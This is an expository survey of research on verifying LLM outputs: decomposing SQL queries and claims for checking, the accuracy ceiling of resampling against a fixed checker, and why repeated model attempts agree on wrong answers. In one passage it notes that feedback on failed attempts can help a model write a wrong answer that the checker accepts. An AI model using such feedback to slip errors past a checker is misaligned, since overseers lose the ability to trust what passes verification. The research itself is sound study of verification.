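A checker that judges a long output in pieces has several chances to reject it, so it will usually catch more errors than one that judges the whole output once. It will also reject more sound outputs. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound pieces, independently of each other, and one rejected piece is enough to reject the output. It will reject 19% of sound outputs with four pieces and 34% of those with eight. To compare the two methods fairly, evaluators have to count false alarms and let the checker judge the whole output as many times as there are pieces.

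*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027) compares checking the parts with checking the whole for database queries. An LLM can turn a person's question about their data into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A wrong query often runs normally and returns plausible results. There is no correct query to compare it with, so a person or another model has to read the SQL and decide whether it answers the question. The paper's system, DecoVal, splits the query into smaller queries, called blocks, which the checker judges one at a time.

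### Cutting a query without changing it

An LLM asked to split a query might silently repair a mistake or add a new one, and the checker would then judge a different query. DecoVal therefore leaves the cutting to an ordinary program and uses LLMs only to rate and describe the blocks:

1. The program turns the query into a plan, which is a tree of operations such as reading a table, joining two tables or filtering rows.
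2. It lists equivalent plans, using rules that only reorder joins and move filters. Selecting the red parts and then joining them to their orders, for example, gives the same rows as joining first and selecting the red parts afterwards.
3. It finds places to cut each plan into blocks. A block reads database tables or the results of other blocks.
4. It scores the possible sets of blocks, chooses the best one, and confirms that substituting the blocks into one another reproduces the original query, mistakes included.
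5. An LLM writes a requirement for each block except the last, based on the question and on the blocks that will use the result. It doesn't see the block's own SQL, so it can't simply describe what that SQL does. A separate call describes what each block passes on.

The score estimates how reliably a checker will judge a set of $n$ blocks:

$$e^{-\mu n}\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\gamma}\,2^{-x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ measures how far block $i$ exceeds limits such as two joins, three conditions or 150 tokens. An LLM supplies $s_i$, a rating of up to 1 for whether the block computes something meaningful and relevant to the question. $\mu$ (0.001) is a small penalty for each judgement, and $\gamma$ (0.25) is the weight of the rating.

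A block with six conditions is 100% over the limit of three, so $x_i=1$ and its estimated reliability halves. Splitting it into two blocks of three conditions each removes that penalty but adds another of about 0.1%. The program makes this split unless the new block would make almost no sense by itself. Zhang and colleagues chose the limits from research on common SQL errors and their own judgement, without fitting them to any particular checker.

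### When correct blocks make a correct query

If every block is correct, the whole query is guaranteed to be correct when three conditions hold. Putting the blocks back together must produce the original query. The description of a block's inputs given to the checker must be true whenever the earlier blocks meet their requirements. The last block's requirement must be the original question.

The proof assumes every block is correct and works upwards from the tables. Blocks that read only tables produce what their requirements ask for, so the blocks that use those results receive the inputs the checker expected. This continues up to the last block, which answers the question. Any wrong query must therefore contain at least one wrong block, so a checker that never misjudged a block would reject every wrong query.

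The program can guarantee that the parts are recombined correctly, but an LLM writes the requirements and descriptions, which may be wrong. In the experiments, GPT-6 Luna wrote both the queries and the requirements, so it could have made the same mistake about a question in both.

The paper's main example is a query for the average yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts. An order counts as small if its quantity is below 20% of the average for the same part. Suppose the SQL omits the condition that restricts the average to the same part, so it compares every order with 20% of the average for all parts. If bolts sell in lots of 1,000 and engines in lots of 2, the cutoffs should be 200 and 0.4. If the overall average is 500, the faulty query uses a cutoff of 100 for both, and practically every engine order counts as small.

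DecoVal splits the faulty query into four blocks, which find the eligible parts, the cutoff for a given part, the orders below that cutoff, and their yearly revenue. The second block is supposed to return the cutoff for a given part, but its SQL takes no part as input. A checker can see this omission without knowing anything about the data, whereas the query read as a whole looks like a sensible filter on quantity.

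### The same number of judgements

The DecoVal test used 305 queries that GPT-6 Luna wrote for questions from two benchmarks, BEAVER and Spider 2.0. Of these, 243 were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the queries in three ways. In one of these, it judged the whole query as many times as DecoVal had blocks, about four on average, and the query was rejected if any judgment went against it.

| What the checker judged | Wrong queries rejected (of 243) | Right queries rejected (of 62) | Recall | Precision |
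|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole query, once | 61 | 6 | 25.1% | 91.0% |
| Whole query, once per block | 83 | 6 | 34.2% | 93.3% |
| Each block | 97 | 8 | 39.9% | 92.4% |

Checking the blocks caught 36 more wrong queries than judging each whole query once. Repetition alone accounts for 22 of these, and dividing the queries into blocks accounts for the other 14, or about 6 percentage points of recall. The precision figures are less impressive than they look. Because 80% of the queries were wrong, even rejecting queries at random would have had a precision of about 80%.

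Four independent judgements of the whole query, each with a 25% chance of catching a wrong one, would together catch 68% of wrong queries. Repeating the judgement four times caught half that share, so the checker mostly missed the same errors each time. The checker answers a different question when it judges a block, which may be why checking blocks exposes errors that repetition doesn't.

DecoVal took somewhat more effort than an equal number of whole judgements. Checking a typical query cost $0.08 with DecoVal and $0.02 with one whole judgement. The typical query needed three block judgements, and three whole judgements would have cost about $0.06. The block checks also used requirements that GPT-6 Luna had written at its highest reasoning effort. Some of the 14 extra catches may come from that second reading of the question rather than from the smaller size of the blocks.

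The exact position of the cuts mattered less. With DecoVal's chosen cuts, checking the blocks caught 39.9% of wrong queries and accepted 85.5% of correct ones. With random cuts into the same number of blocks, it caught 39.1% and accepted 83.9%. Cutting wherever the query already contained a named or nested subquery caught slightly more wrong queries (42.0%) but accepted only 74.2% of correct ones.

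Checking the parts raised recall by 7.0 to 16.9 points over a single whole judgement with all three checkers tested, and people gained much more in a small user study. Division helped most with complicated queries, as the scoring formula predicts. Recall rose by 10 to 13 points in the two simplest quarters of the queries and by 17 to 20 points in the two most complex. The check was still far from sufficient on its own, since about 73% of the queries that passed GPT-5.6 Sol's block checks were wrong.

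### More blocks, more false alarms

The team applied two other checking methods to whole queries and to blocks. In a round-trip check, a model translates the SQL back into a question without seeing the original question, then compares the two. In synthetic execution, a model invents a small database and the answer the query should give, and a program runs the query to see whether it returns that answer.

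Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the wrong queries rejected and the right queries accepted. A checker that guesses scores 50%.

| Checking method | Wrong queries rejected, whole → blocks | Right queries rejected, whole → blocks | Balanced accuracy, whole → blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the SQL | 61 → 97 | 6 → 8 | 56.9% → 62.7% |
| Round trip | 43 → 153 | 3 → 26 | 55.6% → 59.7% |
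| Synthetic execution | 188 → 220 | 33 → 46 | 60.5% → 57.4% |

Splitting queries into blocks made synthetic execution worse. It already rejected more than half of the correct queries when it tested them whole, and checking each block gave it more chances to be wrong. With blocks, it caught over 90% of the errors but accepted only 15 of the 62 correct queries.

The best block size depended on the checker. Zhang and colleagues halved the limits in the scoring formula, which raised the average to 7.9 blocks per query. Compared with judging each query as a whole, each checker then caught 27 to 35 percentage points more of the wrong queries but accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the right ones. Smaller blocks made GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stricter but not much better at telling right queries from wrong ones, as their balanced accuracy varied by less than 3 points across all block sizes.

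GPT-5.6 Sol clearly performed best at the default block size, where its balanced accuracy was 5.8 points higher than on whole queries and at least 5.2 points higher than at any other size. This means the equal-effort comparison used the checker for which dividing queries worked best. The test included only 62 correct queries, so each one shifts the acceptance rate by 1.6 points, and small differences between block sizes mean little.

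### Splitting claims in ordinary language

Fact-checking systems often split a claim into sub-claims, check each against evidence, and accept the claim only if the evidence supports every part. But a program can't confirm that the sub-claims mean the same as the original sentence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it surveyed for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. Even a split that preserved truth might lose what the claim implies but doesn't state, which matters when a claim is technically true but misleading.

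Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, tested MiniCheck-7B, a small fact-checking model, on both whole claims and claims split into parts. They measured its performance by F1 score, averaged over true and false claims, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Claims | Whole | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims linking two pieces of evidence | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Linking three pieces | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Linking four pieces | 67.0 | 53.1 |
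| Health claims | 55.6 | 49.5 |

Splitting helped most with complex queries in DecoVal, but here it did the most harm to the most complex claims. One likely reason is that splitting loses the links between facts. For example, the claim that a film's director and composer come from the same city can be false even when the sub-claims "the director comes from a city" and "the composer comes from a city" are both true.

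In an example from Zheng and Lee, GPT-4o split the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches into two sub-claims. The first was that Ronaldo has a team, and the second repeated almost the entire original. The split made nothing easier to check and added a statement that the checker might wrongly reject. The splitting instructions date from 2023 and the checker is a small model, so splitting may reduce accuracy less with newer models.

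The number of sub-claims also matters. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared several splitters on six sets of AI-written text. A splitter that averaged 22.9 sub-claims per text scored 65.5, and one that averaged 1.7 scored 65.9. The paper's own splitter averaged 8.1 and scored 71.8. The finest splitter generated trivial statements such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". The coarsest left true and false statements mixed together, and on one set of long answers it recognised only 8% of the unsupported ones.

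The number of sub-claims doesn't fully explain the scores, because two other splitters with about eight sub-claims scored 69.2 and 69.8, and the coarsest system used a different checker. Magomere and colleagues list further requirements for a good split. The original must imply each sub-claim, and together the sub-claims must cover everything in it that can be checked. Each sub-claim must also make sense alone, with names in place of pronouns.

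They trained their splitter partly on a list of such criteria and partly on whether the checker reached the right verdict. When they rewarded only the format and the checker's verdict, without first training the splitter on good examples, the splitter learned to make fewer, coarser sub-claims. It scored 64.9 on texts unlike those used in training, while the untrained model scored 68.6.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes a fix for splits that remove context. The method uses the sub-claims to organise the search for evidence but scores that evidence against the full claim. A quotation counts as support only if it appears word for word in the source and implies the entire claim. In the film example, two birthplaces would support the claim only if they were the same city.

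### Each sub-claim needs its own evidence

Another possible reason for the mixed results is that sub-claims are often paired with the wrong evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 rumours that spread on Twitter during five news events. They split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators marked each one true, false or unverified and picked out the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

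Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours that had a true or false verdict, using one of three prompts. The first contained the whole rumour and all its evidence. The second listed the sub-claims and repeated all the evidence after each one. The third listed each sub-claim with only its own evidence. Every sub-claim of a rumour went into the same prompt, so the experiment tests the effect of splitting a claim but not the effect of checking each part in a separate call.

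In the main comparison, the prompts with sub-claims also included the annotators' labels. The team then removed the labels or replaced them with Qwen3-14B's own predictions. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model received | Correct labels | No labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | not applicable | 0.564 | not applicable |
| Sub-claims, all evidence repeated | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.434 |
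| Sub-claims, matched evidence | 0.627 | 0.549 | 0.596 |

When the prompt correctly told the model which sub-claims were true, checking them with matched evidence scored 0.063 higher than checking the whole claim. Repeated evidence gave a smaller gain that could be due to chance. Without that help from the prompt, matched evidence did slightly worse than checking the whole claim. The model therefore needs reliable verdicts on the sub-claims as well as matched evidence.

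Matched evidence limited the damage from unreliable verdicts. With predicted labels, the score was 0.596 when the evidence matched and 0.434 when it did not. Both scores come from a smaller test set, so comparing them with each other is more informative than comparing them with the score for checking the whole claim.

Suppose a rumour claims that police arrested a gunman and that he had two accomplices. If the prompt lists both sub-claims and then an article about the arrest, the model still has to work out that the article doesn't mention accomplices. Splitting the rumour has made the prompt longer without showing which sub-claim the article covers. If the model has also received a wrong label for the second sub-claim, the irrelevant article gives it little reason to doubt that label.

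The team found no benefit from repeated evidence on two other datasets, where it used no labels. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which has six to ten sources per claim, F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, it fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither dataset has evidence matched to sub-claims, and producing it by hand takes a lot of work.

Akhter and colleagues also recommend checkers that mark a doubtful sub-claim "unverified" instead of guessing, but their evidence is weak. Qwen3-14B gave this label to 16% of sub-claims and led to a final score of 0.596 with matched evidence. A more cautious model gave it to 35% and did no better, with a score of 0.584. The cautious model also recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for Qwen3-14B.

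### Errors of omission

Checking each claim in an answer won't detect what the answer left out. Similarly, a program that only confirms that each invoice on a list is unpaid will accept a list that omits half of the unpaid invoices.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured this by asking models whether a reference text fully supported an answer. The models either judged the answer as a whole, listed its claims and checked each against the reference, or listed the reference's claims and looked for each in the answer. Each method used one model call. On ASQA, whose questions each have several valid answers, half of the test answers contained only half of the reference content.

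| Model | Whole answer | Answer split | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

Splitting the answer reduced accuracy because the models verified every claim in an incomplete answer and then called the answer fully supported. Splitting the reference gave the models a list of what the answer should contain, and used 28–29% more tokens than judging the whole. On questions where the wrong answers contradicted the reference rather than omitting part of it, splitting the answer was as accurate as judging it whole or up to 3 points better.

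The ranking depends on whether an omission counts as an error. Zhang relabelled 60 answers by a looser standard, where an incomplete answer could still count as fully supported. Splitting the reference then ranked last for all three models, although the differences were only a few answers.

DecoVal splits the answer, a SQL query, into blocks, but it takes each block's requirement from the question. The requirement can therefore include a condition that the SQL lacks, which is how DecoVal finds the missing link between part and average.

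### Conditions for a gain

Splitting can also help with ordinary language. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for false statements about scientific papers in peer reviewers' comments. Reviewers often make claims indirectly. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" implies that they tested only one. An LLM that hasn't read the paper rewrites each comment as up to six explicit statements. A cheap model called Jev then estimates the probability that each statement is true of the paper, and the lowest probability becomes the comment's score.

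On reviews of language-processing papers, splitting comments into separate statements raised Jev's AUROC from 0.499, which is no better than guessing, to 0.630. GPT-5.5 scored 0.632 by reading the paper and judging whole comments, at about twice the cost. On the split statements, GPT-5.5 was no more accurate than Jev, and MiniCheck-7B did worse than on whole comments because it rejected many correct statements. Splitting helps when the whole is too hard for a checker to judge but it can judge the parts with few false alarms. This was true of Jev, but MiniCheck-7B raised too many false alarms on the parts.

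Together, the parts must also mean the same as the original. A program can confirm this for SQL, but not for a sentence. When annotators examined a sample of PremiseCheck's false alarms on the language-processing reviews, they traced 58% to the splitter, which had added to the reviewer's point, changed its focus or made it less clear.

Each part must also be checked against a suitable standard. DecoVal uses a requirement taken from the question. In PremiseCheck, some statements are about the paper, while others rely on general knowledge, such as that a certain method is a common baseline. When Song and colleagues had Jev check every statement only against the paper, AUROC on a set of machine-learning reviews fell from 0.618 to 0.588.

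Some errors are still easier to see in the whole. DecoVal's block checks missed 13 wrong queries that a single judgement of the whole query caught. In one of them, an early step kept rows that had no match in another table, and a later grouping turned each of those rows into a spurious result. The two steps were in different blocks, and each looked right by itself. The proof guarantees that a wrong query contains a wrong block, but the checker can fail to recognise it.

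Adding one judgement of the whole query to the block checks raised the number of wrong queries caught from 97 to 110, with at most two more false rejections. PremiseCheck also did best when combined with a check of whole comments. When each system checked all the comments in a review together, AUROC was 0.690 for split comments and 0.678 for GPT-5.5 on whole ones. Averaging the two rankings gave 0.715.

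## How much does resampling a flagged output help?

When a checker flags an output, the simplest response is to ask the model again. Each new attempt makes it more likely that some answer will pass. But if the model, the prompt and the checker stay the same, an answer that passes on the fifth attempt is no more reliable than one that passes on the first, because the checker is just as likely to accept a wrong answer.

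### What another attempt changes

Suppose a model gets a subtask right 60% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 54% chance of producing a right answer that the checker accepts (0.6 × 0.9) and an 8% chance of producing a wrong one that it accepts (0.4 × 0.2). In the other 38% of cases, the checker rejects the answer and the system tries again with the same odds.

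| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 74.5% | 11.0% | 14.4% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 12.2% | 5.5% | 87.1% |
| 5 | 86.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 87.1% | 12.9% | under 0.01% | 87.1% |

Retrying is useful here because it raises the chance of getting a right answer from 54% to 87%. It also raises the chance of accepting a wrong one from 8% to 13%, so about 87% of accepted answers are right with or without retrying.

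Liu and colleagues prove this for any model and checker that stay fixed. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the checker rejects an attempt, and $w$ the probability that an attempt is wrong and passes. To accept a wrong answer on attempt $r$, the system must first reject $r-1$ answers, which gives a probability of $\rho^{r-1}w$. Adding this up over $R$ attempts gives

$$w\left(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{R-1}\right)=\frac{w(1-\rho^R)}{1-\rho}.$$

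The probability of accepting anything at all is $1-\rho^R$. Dividing by it gives the accepted-output error,

$$\alpha=\frac{w}{1-\rho},$$

which doesn't contain $R$. In the example it is 0.08/0.62, or 12.9%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the same limit in terms of the checker's habits. If the model is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a share $\tau$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones, the chance of ending with a right answer after $N$ attempts is

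$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

The fraction is the upper limit, which is 0.54/0.62, or about 87%, with the numbers above. The bracket only determines how quickly the system approaches that limit.

The argument that resampling has an accuracy ceiling comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan's *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by generating new versions of a program until one passed the benchmark's unit tests, which miss some bugs. They then used a larger set of hidden tests to check which of the passing programs were correct. For several weak models, the passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries would have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

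### A chain of a hundred steps

In a chain, a step can fail because every attempt is rejected or because a wrong answer passes. Let $\rho$ now be the highest rejection rate at any step, and $\alpha$ the highest accepted-output error, given that all earlier results are correct. Each step then succeeds with probability at least $(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)$, so Liu and colleagues' bound for $N$ steps is

$$P(\text{all steps right})\ge\left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N.$$

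Allowing more attempts brings $1-\rho^R$ closer to 1 but does not change $(1-\alpha)^N$, so the limit on accepted-output error given at the start, about 0.05% for 100 steps and a 95% target, applies however many attempts the system allows. With the checker in the example above, accepted-output error is about 250 times that limit.

Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 100 steps and at most 12 attempts at each. They assume that the checker rejects half of all attempts and that 0.02% of the answers it accepts are wrong. The probability of 12 rejections in a row is $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.024%, so each step succeeds with probability at least $0.99976\times0.9998\approx0.99956$, and all 100 succeed with probability at least 95.6%. With a cap of 11, the bound would be 93.3%, so 12 is the smallest cap that meets a 95% target. The system could need up to 1,200 attempts but will use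 fewer than 200 on average, because most steps pass on the first or second attempt.

The next table keeps the 50% rejection rate and varies the cap and the accepted-output error.

| Attempts allowed per step | Error 0.02% | Error 0.1% | Error 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 8 | 66% | 61% | 25% |
| 12 | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| 20 | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| No limit | 98% | 90% | 37% |

In this example, the cap on attempts matters more than the checker when it is below about ten. With a higher cap, almost all the remaining failures are wrong answers that passed the check, and only a better checker or a better model can reduce them.

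Liu and colleagues' experiments do not test the theorem directly, because they used pairs of unrelated maths problems and whole arithmetic answers instead of long chains with a check after each step. On the paired problems, the system also carried several candidates forward and continued even when none had passed.

The arithmetic results do show how much retries could help with a perfect checker, because the team compared every answer with the known solution. A small DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. The same model solved no base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits in 32 attempts. A larger DeepSeek model solved 14% of six-digit multiplications on the first attempt and 84% within 32. If every problem had been equally hard, the larger model would have solved about 99% within 32 attempts, so some problems must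 have been much harder than others.

The theorem also assumes that the model makes every attempt at a step under the same conditions. Telling the model why its last answer failed breaks this assumption. The feedback may help the model find the mistake, but may also help it write a wrong answer that the checker accepts. This risk disappears only when the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with the solver that checked chip designs.

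### Why late acceptances deserve less trust

The constant 87% in the first table applies to one subtask. In a batch of mixed difficulty, the easy subtasks tend to pass early and the hard ones remain, so answers accepted on later attempts are wrong more often.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on short programming tasks. The model solves 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. Working through their formulas gives:

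| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still unsolved | Programs passing on this attempt that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

Whether another attempt is worthwhile then depends on how much harm a mistake does. If an accepted error does as much harm as a correct program does good, an attempt is worthwhile only if more than half of the programs accepted on that attempt are correct, so the system should stop after two attempts. If an error does twice as much harm, more than two-thirds must be correct, and the system should stop after one. If it does ten times as much harm, the system shouldn't use the model for this job at all. These calculations assume that giving up does neither good nor harm and that computing is free.

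In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with real programs, when one error cancelled out the value of four correct programs, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models examined. Reliability fell steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for Code Llama, and they found no obvious reason for the difference.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took before a solution passed an automatic checker, then had human experts re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the problem had taken two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. The paper also raises a concern about solutions that reach the right answer through broken logic, so these rates may be higher than the share of wrong final answers. Two LLM judges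 doing the same job found far fewer errors, 24% and 13% in the last group, so a team that audits its checker with another model may badly underestimate how many wrong solutions the checker accepts.

Repeated failure is also a reason to use the next attempt on a different subtask. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many inputs. A fifth attempt is useful only if the first four fail and it succeeds, which has probability $p(1-p)^4$. That is 8% for a subtask the model gets right 20% of the time, 1% for one it gets right 1% of the time, and almost zero for one it gets right 90% of the time. Yet at least 13 of the 221 papers Bae surveyed give the most attempts to the hardest inputs.

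It is hard to tell which inputs a model will keep failing however often it is resampled. Resampling each unsolved input in turn solved 14% of the hardest set. Bae raised this to 27% by using a related model's past success rates on the same inputs to choose which ones to resample. Without those success rates, no method did better than taking the inputs in turn. The gain also almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers. Most of these results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and Bae does not settle whether the gains are as large for the strongest reasoning models.

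### Can extra judges raise the ceiling?

Accepting an answer only if several checks all approve it can reduce errors among accepted answers, which extra attempts can't do. Suppose the system from the first example does this and the checks make independent mistakes. With three checks, 0.7% of accepted answers are wrong. With five, 0.04% are wrong, which is just inside the limit for a hundred-step chain. But five checks also reject many right answers, and the share of attempts that pass drops from 62% with one check to 35%.

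Retries can replace good outputs that a strict check rejects, so they help reliability indirectly by making a strict check practical. Iyengar shows what happens without retries, using an agent that fixes software bugs and an LLM that judges its fixes. With one attempt per bug, discarding fixes that the judge scored below 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because nothing replaced the good fixes that were discarded. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

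The 0.04% figure holds only if judges make mistakes independently, but real judges often make the same ones. Iyengar examined how eight LLM judges graded 11,015 wrong answers to competition maths problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. A third of those answers were each accepted by at least six judges, so a majority vote would not have rejected them.

Extra judges can even lower the ceiling. Dividing the top and bottom of the ceiling formula by $\tau p$ gives

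$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{f}{\tau}},$$

so for a given model, only the ratio $f/\tau$ matters. A majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

Iyengar constructs a case in which 40% of answers are right, and every judge accepts the same 90% of those. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing, and a judge accepts these 75% of the time. A judge accepts the other wrong answers 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, and the ceiling on accuracy is 56%. A very large panel accepts all the convincing wrong answers and none of the others, which raises the share accepted to 60% and lowers the ceiling to 50%.

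Real judges gave mixed results. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge.

| | MATH-500, one verdict → nine | GPQA, one verdict → nine |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | up by a factor of 1.05 | down to 0.75 of its earlier rate |
| Acceptance of right answers | up by a factor of 1.03 | up by a factor of 1.07 |
| Tasks on which the ceiling moved | lower on 61% | higher on 86% |
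| Average ceiling | 72% → 72% | 57% → 64% |

The benefit of the extra verdicts could not be predicted from the number of judges alone. On MATH-500, the verdicts did not help, but they did little harm. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they raised the share of questions with a correct final answer by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

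All of Iyengar's data come from public releases, and many of the models are old. The MATH-500 and GPQA answers are from Llama 3.1, another set of maths answers is from Llama 3 and Gemma, and the models on one coding benchmark range from CodeGen-6B to GPT-4o. Some of the maths and programming results also use a simulated checker. Stroebl and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and earlier. The formulas still apply to newer models, but the percentages will probably be different.

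### Setting up the loop

A cap on retries saves attempts and keeps errors out. Without one, the system would retry a subtask that the model can't do, or one whose input is already wrong, until a bad answer passed the check. The cap can be higher when the checker is very precise, and it should be low when accepted errors would do serious harm. A high cap doesn't help on steps where the model makes the same mistake every time.

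Some actions also need a check before the system retries. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a second request could pay the supplier twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested two workflows in a simulator and found that agents were more reliable when they checked the state of the outside system before retrying. As a next step, it suggests letting an agent that is unsure of the outcome wait and check again, ask a person, or stop.

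Choosing a cap and a checker requires measurements from the actual job. Iyengar's method starts with a labelled pilot. The model answers each task in a sample, usually 8 to 64 times, and someone records whether each answer is right and whether the checker accepts it. The ceiling formula, adjusted for differences in difficulty and for judges' common mistakes, then predicts which combination of models, attempts and checks will do best within a budget. On tasks outside the pilot, some version of the method always came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model", lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

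A pilot large enough to choose a setup may be far too small to show that a long chain is safe. *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a step checker using GPT-5.6 Luna on 73 cases. The checker accepted 36 outputs, one of which was wrong, for an error rate of 2.8% among accepted outputs. At that rate, a hundred steps would all be right only 6% of the time. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.1% or as high as 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, a team would have to inspect about 6,000 accepted outputs and find no errors. Few teams will do that by hand, so a guarantee for a long chain realistically requires a checker whose reliability follows from how it works, such as a solver.

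The pilot also goes out of date when the model changes. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch. Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept all its correct programs. A team that reused the 1.5% figure would expect 0.2% of accepted programs to be wrong, but the real figure would be 3.3%. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models' accepted programs are wrong more often, because weak models submit many more wrong programs.

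When a subtask reaches the cap, the system should escalate it. In the hundred-step example, a cap of five attempts leaves about three steps unresolved on average. If the run stops at the first of these, it has a 4% chance of finishing correctly. If a person or a stronger model resolves them correctly, the chance rises to 98%, compared with 96% if the system allows 12 attempts and then stops. A lower cap also lets fewer errors through when the checker is weak. In the first table, escalating after one attempt leaves 8% of subtasks with an accepted wrong answer and 38% needing help, while escalating after three leaves 12% and 5%. The system can skip retries for subtasks that the model has failed in past runs, or that a signal such as LEASH's activation score predicts it will fail.

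## Why do repeated attempts agree on the same wrong answer?

Retries and votes work only if a model's attempts go wrong in different ways. If the model usually makes the same mistake on a subtask, most attempts will agree on that wrong answer, and the agreement will look just like agreement on a right one.

Repeated attempts often agree on a wrong answer when the question is hard. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by participants in a graduate course, mostly by asking a model the same question 50 times with prompts they wrote themselves. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it gave a high-agreement wrong answer for every participant who asked, though a few of these may be mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4.1 is an older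 model, but in a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

### What agreement measures

Suppose a subtask has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. Two attempts then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 9.5% whether the model is right 95% of the time or 5% of the time. The disagreement rate measures how strongly the model prefers one answer, but not whether that answer is right. Althoubi cites work by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.46 on errors that every sample repeated.

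Voting strengthens whatever preference the model already has. With only two possible answers, the majority is right this often:

| Votes | Each attempt right 60% of the time | Each attempt right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When a model reasons at length, its wrong answers to the same problem can become more alike. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons across models and datasets. However, it also reduced the share of problems on which the model was wrong more often than right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out,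 and in the wider set of eight models, voting removed about a quarter of the errors on competition mathematics whether or not the models reasoned at length.

### A puzzle with a few hard steps

Meyerson and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi run succeeded because the model strongly favoured a wrong answer at hardly any step. *LEAD*, published in March 2026, tests a puzzle where this happens at several steps. Checkers Jumping uses a row of $2n+1$ cells, with $n$ red checkers on the left, $n$ blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The player must swap the two groups. Checkers only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, or 195 for 13 checkers a side.

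Every prompt contained a winning strategy, and the model had to write each move and the resulting board without using any tools. The team compared three ways of running the puzzle:

- In single-shot execution, the model wrote the entire solution in one response.
- With restarts, it solved as many moves as it could, and a new call continued from the last position.
- With full isolation, each call received the current position and made one move.

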